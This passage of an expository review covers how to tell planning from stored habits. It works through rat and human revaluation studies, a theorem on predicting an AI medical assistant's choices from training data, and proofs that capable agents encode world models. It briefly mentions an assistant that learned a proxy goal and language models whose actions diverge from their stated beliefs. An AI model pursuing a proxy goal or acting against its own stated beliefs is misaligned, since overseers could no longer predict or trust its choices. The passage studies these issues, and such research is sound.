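| After the rewards swap | 10 and 1 | 1 and 10 | 1 and 10 |
| After the links swap | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 | 1 and 10 |

When the rewards swap, the learner with the successor representation updates R, multiplies it by the old M and chooses correctly. When the links swap, it updates the rows of M for 3 and 4, but the rows for 1 and 2 still contain the old destinations, so it goes to 1 as if that still led to 5. The planner stores only single steps and combines 1–3 with 3–6 when it has to choose, so it switches to 2. A learner with stored values alone fails both tests because its values for 1 and 2 haven't changed.

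A few return trips would erase these differences. Suppose each trip through 1 moves its row of M halfway towards the updated row for 3, and likewise for 2 and 4. After the links swap, one trip along each route brings both values to 5.5. A second trip along each brings them to 3.25 and 7.75, and the learner prefers 2. A learner with stored values and the same learning rate would reach the same values. A tester who allowed two practice runs along each route would therefore see all three learners choose correctly.

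The successor representation falls between the two original types of policy. Unlike a simple repertoire, it stores predictions of consequences, and it can combine them with new rewards. But it made those predictions earlier and can't break them down into individual steps when it acts. Russek and colleagues apply the same distinction to experiments that go back to the psychologist Edward Tolman. In latent learning, a rat explores a maze without food and later uses what it learned when food appears. In a detour test, a barrier blocks the usual path. The successor representation explains latent learning well, but its simplest form fails at detours.

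The contents of M also depend on how the learner behaved before. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, connect this to differences between groups of rats in older experiments. In one study, rats learned a maze faster if their earlier, unrewarded trips had ended where food was later placed than if experimenters had removed them from any part of the maze. In another, rats had to swim to a hidden platform. Rats that experimenters had repeatedly put in the wrong place were slower than newcomers to find the platform at first, but became faster than the newcomers after learning the right place.

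Menezes and colleagues simulated learners that explored for 50 trials without a reward, then had 50 trials with one. As with the rats, exploration that ended at the future reward location helped most, because of how it shaped the stored map. All the learners used the same method, but how well each coped with a new reward varied with where it had been before, so its flexibility depended partly on its training distribution.

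### A new reward off the usual path

A learner that fails after links change may not have a stored map. It could be a planner that is slow to notice new links and quick to notice new rewards. A third test, policy revaluation, addresses this by changing only a reward, but in a place the learner had no reason to visit.

Suppose room 1 leads to rooms 2 and 3. Room 2 leads to room 4, worth nothing, and room 5, worth 15. Room 3 leads to room 5 and to room 6, worth 30. A learner soon prefers to go through room 3 to room 6. If it is in room 2, it goes to room 5. Now a reward of 45 appears in room 4, and the learner discovers it on trips that start in room 2.

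Back in room 1, a planner calculates that going through room 2 can bring 45. A learner with a successor representation multiplies the 45 by its expected number of visits to room 4, which is zero, so it still values room 2 at 15 and goes to room 3. The test distinguishes this learner from a planner that is merely slow to learn links, which should do well here because no link has changed.

### What people did

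Ida Momennejad and colleagues gave people these tests in 2017. In the first experiment, 58 people watched sequences of pictures that led to rewards, much like the routes 1–3–5 and 2–4–6, and then said which starting picture they preferred. Each person played 20 games. The rewards swapped in eight games, the links swapped in another eight, and nothing changed in the other four. People saw the changes only from the middle pictures onwards.

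People's preferences shifted more after the rewards swapped than after the links swapped (p < 0.01). But they still shifted more after the links swapped than in games without a change (p < 0.001). Someone relying only on stored values would not shift in either case, and a perfect planner would shift equally in both. People also took longer to answer after the links changed, possibly because they had to plan more.

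The second experiment added policy revaluation and had people make their own choices as they moved through the rooms of a castle. The analysis included the 88 of 115 participants who had learned the right routes. The odds that someone switched their first choice were about 2.2 times as high after a change of rewards as after a change of links, and about 1.9 times as high as after policy revaluation. Switching did not differ significantly between link changes and policy revaluation, but people switched more in both conditions than when nothing had changed. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people probably combine a successor representation with some planning. The policy revaluation result was important to this conclusion because a planner that was just slow to learn links should have done better in that condition.

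However, *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen, 2024) reproduced the difference between reward changes and link changes without a table of expected visits. Its model stores individual experiences, each consisting of a stimulus, its context and its outcome. When a stimulus appears again, the model retrieves a mixture of past experiences, giving more weight to those that resemble the present situation. A person could guess in the same way whether a new dish will taste good, by remembering similar dishes and restaurants. The same model also reproduced results on how people divide experience into events and learn categories, which makes it a more serious rival than a model built for this task alone.

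### A larger study with a different result

*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) repeated the three tests with 520 people, half of whom had risky drinking habits. Half of each group looked for cash in a virtual apartment, and the other half looked for drinks in a virtual bar. Each environment had ten rooms and four routes. After 24 learning trials, people made nine trips that started in later rooms, where something had changed. They then chose a route from the first room five times without finding out where it led, so they could not relearn.

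The researchers also tested people with a new reward in an empty room on the way to an old reward. They expected this change to be hard for a learner whose map included only places that had held rewards before. People adjusted to it about as well as to an ordinary change of rewards.

As in 2017, people adjusted much better to new rewards than to new links. In the whole sample, the odds of a switch were about 25 times as high after a change of rewards as after a change of links. Unlike in 2017, people adjusted to policy revaluation about as well as to an ordinary change of rewards, and the odds of a switch were about 20 times as high as after a change of links. The 130 low-risk drinkers who searched the apartment switched no more often after a change of links than when no switch was called for.

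Neither a standard successor representation nor a planner that learns links and rewards equally well can explain this pattern. The two remaining explanations are the planner that is slow to learn links, which the 2017 results counted against, and a successor representation that reflects random choices instead of the person's usual ones.

In the example with six rooms, such a map gives each exit the same weight. At first, room 2 is worth (0 + 15)/2 = 7.5 and room 3 is worth (15 + 30)/2 = 22.5. When the reward of 45 appears in room 4, the value of room 2 rises to 30, and the learner switches to room 2. The learner still fails when the links between rooms change, because its map is then out of date.

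Musial and colleagues think the design of their task may have encouraged people to form this kind of map. The first four trials of each environment took people along every route once, before they could develop a preference. If so, this early experience may explain why the 2026 task produced a more flexible stored map than the other study did.

The evidence somewhat favours the random-choice map. It fitted people's choices better, particularly when combined with stored values. People also responded faster after a change of links (552 milliseconds on average) than after a change of rewards (599) or policy revaluation (616), which is hard to reconcile with laborious planning. In 2017, people had responded more slowly after a change of links than after a change of rewards. Musial and colleagues say their data can't settle the matter. They suggest giving people more trips through the changed rooms,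 which should help a planner that is slow to learn links but not someone with a stored map.

Contrary to the researchers' expectation, risky drinkers did not rely more on a stored map than other people did. But both groups adjusted less well to new rewards in a bar setting than in an apartment setting, and they seemed to rely more on stored values in the bar. They had learned the best routes equally well in both settings, so their performance in training would not have revealed this difference.

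### Relearning without leaving the spot

The rule against relearning does not stop an animal from replaying old experiences from memory. Russek and colleagues describe learners that do this between trials. After the links swap, such a learner might replay the remembered step from 1 to 3 and update its values for 1, as if it had made the trip. In the earlier example, two replays of each first step would have the same effect as two return trips, and the learner would choose correctly on its first real trial. With enough replay, even a learner with only stored values can do about as well as a planner on all three tests. Another of their learners keeps single steps in memory and rebuilds M when it has to choose, which is close to planning.

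| Learner | New reward on a usual path | New links | New reward off the usual path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Successor map of usual choices | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Successor map of random choices | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Planner that is slow to learn links | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stored values with enough replay | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Planner | Passes | Passes | Passes |

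Whether the learner with replay counts as planning depends on when the computation has to happen. It works out the consequences of its actions beforehand, during replay, and only looks up a value when it acts, so at that moment it is a repertoire. Shortening the time between the change and the test might distinguish it from a planner, because it needs that time for replay, whereas a planner needs time at the moment of choice.

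Each test therefore separates a planner from one class of repertoire. Changing the rewards exposes stored values, and changing the links exposes a stored map. A tester could also expose the map of random choices without changing any links. Room 2 would start with four exits, three worth nothing and one worth 15, and the tester would then put the 45 behind one of the empty exits. This would raise the room's average value only from 3.75 to 15. A learner using the map would stay with room 3, which has an average value of 22.5, while a planner would go for the 45.

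No test of this kind works against every repertoire, because each one depends on what the learner has stored and has had time to update. Akam and colleagues suggest that behaviour alone may sometimes be insufficient and that researchers could also record from the brain. Manusky and colleagues held their mice's heads still in a frame for this reason, so that a microscope could follow the same neurons from the first lever presses until the press became a habit.

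## A medical assistant whose training behaviour fits two world models

Suppose we know that a system plans, using a causal model of its surroundings to pick the action with the best expected outcome. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that watching such a system in training is often not enough to work out what it would do somewhere new, even with unlimited training data. Two planners with the same goal can agree about everything that happened in training and still choose differently when one condition changes.

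The paper's main example is an AI assistant that helps choose between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. The question is what the assistant would choose for patients who also take a drug that improves their blood pressure.

### Causal models, shifts and grounding

In a structural causal model, each observed variable is a function of some of the other observed variables and of hidden ones, and the hidden variables have a probability distribution. No variable can affect itself, even through other variables. In the example, the observed variables are the treatment D, the blood pressure Z and the outcome Y, which is 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it doesn't. A hidden variable U stands for everything else about the patient, such as fitness or attitude to health.

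A shift changes the functions that determine one or more variables and leaves the other functions unchanged. The simplest shift fixes a variable at one value. The second drug does this by setting blood pressure, Z, to 1 in every patient, which Bellot and colleagues write as do(Z = 1). This differs from observing that a patient's blood pressure is already 1, because a patient who already had that blood pressure may be unusual in other ways too.

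The assistant has its own causal model, which may differ from the true one. Its beliefs are the probabilities that follow from its model, and it picks the treatment with the highest expected Y according to that model. Bellot and colleagues call it grounded if, for every treatment d,

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V)

Here V is all the observed variables, P̂_d is what the assistant's model predicts under treatment d, and P_d is what happens in the training environment. A grounded assistant knows how often each treatment worked at each blood pressure in training. Bellot and colleagues assume grounding, which they consider reasonable for a system that learned from rewards in that environment. The observer knows the same frequencies, so the assistant must have tried both treatments at least occasionally.

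### Five types of patient

Patients fall into five hidden types, each making up 20% of the total. Two causal models, A and B, make the same predictions for each type without the second drug but different predictions with it.

| Type | Blood pressure without the drug | What works without the drug | What works with the drug (A) | What works with the drug (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
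| 2 | 0 | Treatment 1 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
| 3 | 0 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |

Without the drug, treatment 1 works for types 1, 2 and 4, so its probability of success is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Treatment 0 works for types 3 and 4, which gives 0.4. An assistant with either model will prefer treatment 1, and no amount of training data can show which model it has.

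With the drug, the probabilities are:

- In model A, treatment 1 works for types 1, 3, 4 and 5 (0.8), and treatment 0 only for type 4 (0.2).
- In model B, treatment 1 works for types 1 and 4 (0.4), and treatment 0 for types 2, 3, 4 and 5 (0.8).

An assistant with model A will therefore keep choosing treatment 1, while one with model B will switch to treatment 0. The models agree about types 1 and 4, because the drug doesn't change these patients' blood pressure. They disagree about the other 60%, whom nobody saw with a blood pressure of 1 in training.

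### When an observer can rule out a treatment

The preference gap between two decisions is the expected outcome of one minus that of the other, according to the system's own model. An observer can rule out a decision if another decision is better in every model that fits the training data. A system is weakly predictable under a shift if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains. With two treatments, the two conditions are equivalent.

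Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for a shift that fixes some variables at values z, when the system observes the context c. A grounded system is weakly predictable if and only if, for some d and d*,

m_d a_d / (a_d + r_d) − (m_d* a_d* + r_d*) / (a_d* + r_d*) > 0

Here a_d is the share of training cases under decision d in which z and c already occurred together, m_d is the average outcome in those cases, and r_d is the share in which z did not occur. The first fraction is the worst expected outcome for d in any model that fits the data, and the second is the best expected outcome for d*. If the worst expected outcome for d is better than the best for d*, the system will not choose d*.

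If the assistant knows nothing else about the patient, both denominators equal 1. For treatment 1 against treatment 0, the left-hand side becomes

P₁(Z = 1, Y = 1) + P₀(Z = 1, Y = 0) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4

With the treatments exchanged, the lower limit is 0 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Neither limit is positive, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The gap in favour of treatment 1 could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, compared with −1 to 1 without any data. In model B the gap is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, the lowest value the data allow.

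Predictions are more precise if the new condition was already common in training. The drug changes nothing for patients who already had a blood pressure of 1. Treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 for half, so the gap is 0.5. For everyone else, the gap could be anything from −1 to 1. If p is the share of patients who already had a blood pressure of 1, the overall gap is between 0.5p − (1 − p) and 0.5p + (1 − p).

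| Share with a blood pressure of 1 in training | Possible gap in favour of treatment 1 |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.85 to 0.95 |
| 40% | −0.40 to 0.80 |
| 70% | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.35 to 0.55 |

The observer can rule out treatment 0 once the share exceeds two thirds. Even if treatment 0 had never worked in this group, the share would have to exceed one half, and more information about the patient could not lower that threshold. So an observer who relies on training data alone can't rule out any treatment under a condition that was present in fewer than half of training cases.

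### Shifts that are only partly known

The assistant has exact information about what the second drug does to blood pressure, but in practice it might be told only that a hospital's patients are different. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system is told which variables have changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any choice the system might make, however much training data there is (Theorem 3). Some model that fits the data always allows a change that gives every patient a blood pressure at which treatment 1 fails and treatment 0 works, and another allows a change with the opposite result.

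It helps if the system and the observer also know how common each context is in the new environment (Theorem 4). In Bellot and colleagues' example, the assistant moves from mostly young patients to older ones, and the share with high blood pressure (now the meaning of Z = 1) rises from 40% to 90%. For patients with high blood pressure, the lower limit on the gap in favour of treatment 1 is then 1 − 1.4/0.9, or about −0.56. For treatment 0 it is −1, so the data provide no limit.

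Knowing the frequency is of limited use, because a different 40% of patients could have high blood pressure in the new hospital. If model B is right and these patients are types 2 and 3, treatment 0 will work for all of them and treatment 1 for none, even though the frequency is the same as in training. Theorem 4 also gives only a sufficient condition, so a system that fails it might still be predictable.

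Grounding the assistant in several environments can narrow the range (Theorem 2). Suppose a shift will fix both blood pressure and diet, and the assistant is also grounded in a ward that already controlled diet. The observer can then use whichever environment gives the tighter limit for each treatment, so the range is never wider than with the original environment alone.

### Looser assumptions

Real systems may have slightly wrong beliefs, make imperfect choices or pursue a goal other than the one their designers intended. Bellot and colleagues show how to loosen each assumption, though doing so usually widens the range.

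For approximate grounding, they allowed the assistant's probabilities to differ from the real ones by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. They sampled distributions within this distance and found lower limits of −0.55 and −0.88, compared with −0.4 and −0.8 before. Random samples can miss the worst case, and moving exactly 0.1 of probability in the least favourable direction for each treatment gives lower limits of −0.6 and −0.9.

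For approximate maximisation, the theorem assumes that the system reliably prefers one decision to another only if the first is better by more than some margin λ. The left-hand side then has to exceed λ instead of 0.

The assistant might also have learned a proxy goal, as the CoinRun agents did. Suppose it pursues its own idea of health, Y*, and Y* is good at least 90% of the time when the measured outcome is good. The lower limits are then 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 for treatment 1 and 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82 for treatment 0. If no connection between the two goals is known, both limits are −1. *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* describes a similar problem, where the observer knows neither the beliefs nor the goal. Alice's play in the last round against Bob may fit both the explanation that she thinks her hand is better and wants to win money, and the explanation that she thinks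 it is worse and wants to lose money. Grounding helps with this problem in training because it fixes the assistant's beliefs, but it doesn't fix them for patients on the second drug.

Models A and B can disagree because a patient's hidden type influences both blood pressure and the response to treatment. If the observer could assume that the assistant's model excluded any such common influence, success rates among patients who already had a blood pressure of 1 would apply to everyone on the drug. Treatment 1 would then succeed 100% of the time and treatment 0 only 50%, so the observer could predict treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker assumption also narrows the range. Under this assumption, the common influence disappears once the observer accounts for another measured variable.

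### What a surprising prescription shows

Suppose the assistant has nearly always chosen treatment 1, and then chooses treatment 0 for the first patient who takes the second drug. A planner with model B would make the same choice, so a doctor could be wrong to conclude that the assistant never understood the disease and only had a stored habit of choosing treatment 1, which broke down in an unfamiliar case.

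| System | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with model A | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| Planner with model B | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| Repertoire that always chooses treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| Repertoire with treatment 0 as its default for new cases | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |

The second drug is therefore a poor separating test, even though it is missing from the repertoire and both planners' world models cover it. A tester also needs to know what the planner's model predicts. The burst water main was a good test for the delivery robots because we assumed that the replanning robot's map showed the way round it. In revaluation experiments, the experimenter controls what the animal learns about the change before it chooses. A doctor could similarly show the assistant records of how often each treatment worked in patients on the drug. Both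 planners should then choose the more successful treatment, while an assistant relying on a repertoire with no response to such records would choose the same treatment as before.

A surprising choice is more informative if the theorem rules it out. If 90% of training patients already had a blood pressure of 1, a grounded planner with the intended goal would never choose treatment 0. An assistant that chose it would violate at least one of the assumptions. It might be a repertoire, but it might also be a planner with false beliefs about the training environment or a different goal.

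The example also shows that counterfactually robust definitions are ambiguous. Suppose model A is true. The planner with model B then chooses a treatment that works for 20% of patients on the drug, while the repertoire that always chooses treatment 1 succeeds with 80%. The repertoire passes and the planner fails if a goal-directed policy must actually serve the goal, but the planner passes if a policy only has to choose what its world model predicts will serve the goal. The second reading seems closer to what people mean by pursuing a goal, since a doctor who prescribes the wrong drug because of a false belief is still trying to cure the patient. But to apply it, a tester has to find out what the system believes, and the theorem shows that training behaviour may not reveal this.

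### Does the system have a world model?

Every number in Theorem 1 describes how often treatments work. A hospital could obtain these numbers from a randomised trial without any AI, and they would be the same whether the assistant was a planner or a repertoire that copied one. The theorem's only claim about the assistant is an assumption that a causal model guides its choices, and people dispute whether this is true of trained policies.

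Bellot and colleagues use "world model" in a weak sense. The causal model has to represent the system's decisions in a way that fits its behaviour, but it need not correspond to anything in the system's architecture. They cite Halpern and Piermont's *Subjective Causality* (2024), which shows when such a representation exists. It starts from a decision maker's preferences over interventions, including conditional ones such as borrowing a million dollars if the interest rate is 5%. It proves that these preferences satisfy five axioms if and only if some causal model, with probabilities and utilities, represents them as maximising expected utility.

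Halpern and Piermont infer causal beliefs from indifference. Suppose a doctor sees no difference in value between giving a drug and giving it while also setting the patient's blood pressure to 1. The doctor then acts as if the drug already had that effect. But a doctor who doesn't care about blood pressure would also be indifferent, and then several causal models can fit the same preferences. Halpern and Piermont need a stronger version of one axiom to make the model unique.

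The preferences in this theorem cover interventions that may never have happened in training, so we can't establish from a training record that a system satisfies the axioms. A repertoire could also satisfy them if it had a suitable response to every choice between interventions. In their conference poster, Bellot and colleagues also attribute a world model to a system that adapts to a large enough set of shifts, or to one that does well at a diverse set of simple goals. Both grounds require evidence from many situations or tasks, so neither helps an observer who has seen the system do only one task in one environment.

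One can fit a world model and a utility function even to a policy that acts at random, as *General agents contain world models* (2025) points out, so a useful test has to limit which explanations count. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this by letting a system's utility depend on its action and the unknown state of the world, but not on the particular case in front of it. Otherwise one could explain any action by saying that the system valued taking that action in that case.

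Yamin and colleagues used this approach to test whether language models' stated probabilities could explain their decisions in four kinds of diagnostic task. If a stated probability contains all the information the model used to decide, also knowing the decision shouldn't help predict whether the patient has the disease. They found that it did help, though only slightly for the strongest models. This matters for the medical assistant because the obvious way to learn whether it has model A or B is to ask it. Bellot and colleagues leave such answers out, partly because a system's words may not match its actions. The diagnostic results suggest this is less of a problem with strong models, but the tasks did not cover the effects of an intervention like the second drug.

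There is also evidence that beliefs predict what language models do in new situations. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 differently worded questions about the same unknown fact. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single degree of belief from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. This worked well for the most capable models, even when the method was fitted on two areas and tested on the third with a new type of question. It worked much less well for weaker models.

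These results support the idea that a strong model's decisions reflect something like a belief, but a causal model involves much more than a degree of belief about one fact. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs can change with its reasoning. When they sampled several lines of reasoning about the same case from two models, differences in reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in the models' stated probabilities. The theorem, however, assumes that one fixed causal model guides the system. If the assistant reasons before each prescription, it might choose treatment 1 for one patient on the drug and treatment 0 for an identical patient.

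A system can also fail to act on what it knows. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the language model gpt-oss-20b in a small grid world where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated its beliefs from its internal activations and its preferences from its moves, then calculated how much expected value it lost by not choosing the best action given those beliefs and preferences. The average loss was 0.47 when it had to act immediately and 0.27 when it could reason first. Some of this loss may be measurement error, because the estimated preferences correctly predicted only 45% of moves in new states even when the model could reason first. But in three of the failures they describe, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly said the way was blocked when asked separately.

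## A policy that can reach many goals

Bellot and colleagues had to assume that a causal model guides the medical assistant's choices, because a record of one task in one environment can't show that one does. A system that does well at many tasks provides more evidence. *General agents contain world models* proves that an observer can work out how such a system's environment behaves from the system's choices alone. The proof holds whether the system plans its actions or looks them up in a table.

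### Goals, depth and failure rate

A goal-conditioned policy takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. The two delivery robots always had the same kind of job, but a goal-conditioned robot could receive a different instruction every morning.

The simplest goals in the theorem are to be in a certain state or to take a certain action, whether now, at the next step or eventually. Several of these can form a sequence, and the goal's depth n is the number of items in it. "Go to the depot, then to the customer's door, then ring the bell" has a depth of three. A goal can also consist of alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of such a goal is that of its longest alternative.

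The failure rate δ compares the policy with the best possible one. For every goal of depth n or less,

P(policy achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best policy achieves the goal)

If the best possible robot would succeed 60% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.5 must succeed at least 30% of the time. The theorem also assumes there are finitely many states and at least two actions, the transition probabilities never change, and the robot can get from any state to any other. The robot must observe the true state and must not choose its actions at random.

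### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose a robot that drives at a high kerb gets up it with probability p = 0.3. A tester who knows that the robot is competent, but knows nothing about the kerb, can find this number by offering the robot a choice of two goals:

- Beep, then drive at the kerb ten times and get up it at most k times.
- Flash the lights, then drive at the kerb ten times and get up it more than k times.

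The robot has to make all ten attempts and can't influence how many succeed. Its only decision is whether to beep or flash, which amounts to a bet on the number of successes.

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Flash |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Flash |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Flash |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Beep |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Beep |

The best policy first beeps at k = 3, the median number of successes in ten attempts. The median is 3 only if p is between about 0.26 and 0.35, so the tester now knows p to within about 0.05. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives a model of the whole environment.

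An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late. If δ is 0.5, it can choose the less likely option whenever that option is at least half as likely as the other, as it is at k = 2 and k = 3. The first beep could then come at k = 2, 3 or 4. If δ is 0.2, the first beep would still have to come at k = 3.

The error bound follows from how far the switch can be from the average. In N attempts, the number of successes has a mean of Np and a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)). Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean, implies that the switch is at most 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations from the mean. Each attempt adds two items to the goal and the beep or flash adds one, so n = 2N + 1. If p̂ is the tester's estimate, this gives Theorem 1:

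|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the limits are:

| Depth n | Attempts | Failure rate δ | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 25 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 51 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 201 | 100 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2,001 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

The policy in the last row may be only a tenth as likely to succeed as the best one. It still has to encode the probability to within 0.05, because it does at least that well on very long goals.

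The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. Over 100 attempts, even a perfect policy bets that an event will never happen if its probability is below about 0.7% per attempt, so we can't tell from the policy's choices whether such an event is unlikely or impossible.

Goals that the policy must achieve with its very next action don't reveal how likely any action is to succeed. Suppose a robot has the goal of being on the pavement at the next step, and it drives at the kerb instead of waiting. This shows that driving is at least as likely as waiting to get it there, but either probability could still be anything from 0 to 1. Theorem 2 proves that no method can narrow that range, even if the policy is optimal for every immediate goal. The good regulator theorem of 1970 has a similar weakness. A controller that always does the same thing can satisfy it, although people often cite it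 as proof that a good controller must contain a model of what it controls.

### Agents that fail at some goals

The researchers tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. The average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for agents with 500 steps and the shortest goals, and 0.031 for agents with 10,000 steps and the longest goals. Longer goals helped the agents with 500 steps only a little, reducing their error from 0.171 to 0.155.

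Most of the remaining error probably came from gaps in what the agents had learned. In a walk of 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries typically gives an error of about 0.03.

These agents learned explicit models and planned with them, although the tester's method used only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model an agent already has, but it provides little evidence about whether systems trained without a model acquire one.

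Every agent also failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, explains that the method could still work because a low average failure rate over the test goals is enough for a low average error. But a policy could still be badly wrong about 20 of this environment's 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state without much effect on its average error.

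A low failure rate on every goal is a demanding condition. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that a suboptimal policy that responds only to the current state and goal will exceed any fixed failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. For example, a robot that is 90% as likely as the best robot to get through a gate once is only about 12% as likely to get through 20 times in a row.

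Lu and colleagues test transitions one at a time. In a maze with 625 states, they placed a key and a door at transitions where an agent had passed the test, and the agent took nearly the best route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions where it had failed, it often got stuck in loops. The test requires a good estimate of the true transition probabilities, so it can't replace knowledge of the environment. They also prove that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, there is a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. Failures alone therefore don't show whether an agent planned badly or planned well with false beliefs.

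### Random choices, hidden states and fewer goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions and reduces the number of goals.

The policy may now choose at random, as long as δ is below one half. A robot that tosses a coin between beeping and flashing always has at least half the best possible chance of success, so a δ of one half or more would allow it to toss a coin every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. The error bound is also looser, rising from 0.10 to about 0.18 for a probability of 0.5 and 25 attempts, even when δ is 0.

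The result also holds if the policy can't see the true state, even if every state looks the same to it. Such a robot never knows where it is, but the goals have no time limit. After choosing whether to beep or flash, it can move at random until it has made enough attempts at the kerb, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result depends on stating the goals in terms of true states. If the goals were about what the robot observes, and everything looked the same, the robot could be optimal without knowing anything about the environment.

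Nayebi uses bets about future observations, which avoids this oddity. Suppose two corridors lead to junctions that look identical, but turning left leads to a kitchen at one junction and an office at the other. To bet well on what it will see after turning left, an agent has to remember which corridor it came through. The theorem requires the agent to remember such a difference only if it changes the right answer to a bet in the tests.

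Cifuentes's third change is to use goals with only two alternatives, each a single sequence, such as "one success" or "four failures in a row". "At most three successes in ten attempts", by contrast, covers many orders of success and failure. If p is 0.3, one success is more likely than four failures in a row (24%) but less likely than three in a row (34%), so a perfect robot's choices show that p is between about 0.28 and 0.32. Longer runs narrow the range, and the error shrinks roughly in proportion to log n/n, faster than in the original bound.

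### A table that meets the bound

A repertoire can pass all of the original tests at a given depth, and on these goals it is as successful as a perfect planner. With 20 states, 5 actions and 25 attempts per test, it needs 25 stored choices for each of the 2,000 transitions, or 50,000 in total. It also needs 400 entries to direct it back to the place of the next attempt, one for each combination of destination and current state.

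The table must therefore encode the transition probabilities. The 25 stored choices for each transition are some flashes followed by some beeps, so they can be replaced with a single number, the value of k at the first beep. Dividing that number by 25 gives an estimate of the transition's probability. The shortened table is then a list of 2,000 estimated probabilities, much like the one a planner would use.

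A policy for a single goal contains much less information about its environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider someone who knows nothing about the environment and learns which policy is optimal for one reward. With n states and m actions, this provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment for any reward that isn't the same in every state. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment requires 1,900 independent probabilities. Between these extremes, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, prove that agents that can carry out a limited set of intentions must have a partial world model.

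So if a repertoire and a planner pass enough of the same tests, they contain the same information about the environment, to within the error bound. One could conclude that they no longer differ in kind, since both have a world model. *General agents contain world models* similarly argues that no training method can produce a general agent that hasn't learned a world model.

But the same paper acknowledges that its theorem shows the policy encodes a model, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". The repertoire and the planner could still differ in how they store and use the information.

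The difference in storage becomes enormous if the policy has to handle every goal up to a given depth. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. With only two states and two actions, the growth formula gives 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ goals at depth three, a number with more than 1,200 digits. If goals are limited to two alternatives, it gives about 17 million. No one could store a separate response to every goal in the full set, so a system that handled them all would have to compute some responses or share them between goals. But the 50,400 entries above are enough to encode the model, and like the 256 tic-tac-toe tables, they take up little space.

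The difference in use shows up when a fact changes. Suppose the council lowers the kerb, so that the robots now get up it 90% of the time, and both receive the new figure. The planner replaces 0.3 with 0.9 and uses it in its next plan. In the table, 16 of the 25 stored choices about getting up the kerb are now wrong, and they stay wrong until someone rewrites them. Someone could extract the probabilities from the table, correct one and plan with the result, but the table contains nothing that does this.

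For predicting what a robot will do after such a change, this favours the view that the two still differ. It also shows that finding a world model in a policy isn't enough to tell whether the policy is a planner. We also need to know whether correcting the model would change what the policy does.

### Changing the world instead of the goal

The lowered kerb is outside the theorem, which covers many goals in one environment whose probabilities never change.

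Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, keep the goal fixed and change the environment instead. Their agent is told what has changed and then makes one decision. The changes are "local interventions", which alter a variable regardless of the values of the others, for example by fixing its value or reversing it. The agent also has to handle mixtures, in which each of several changes happens with a known probability.

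Suppose a program decides whether to put a waterproof cover on a parcel. A cover on a dry parcel is as bad as no cover on a wet one, and the chance of rain is 20%. The tester announces that the route will pass under a sprinkler with probability q. The chance that the parcel gets wet is then

q + (1 − q) × 0.2

This reaches one half at q = 0.375, where a perfect program starts using the cover. A tester who sees the program switch there can calculate that the chance of rain is 20%, much as the first beep revealed the probability of getting up the kerb.

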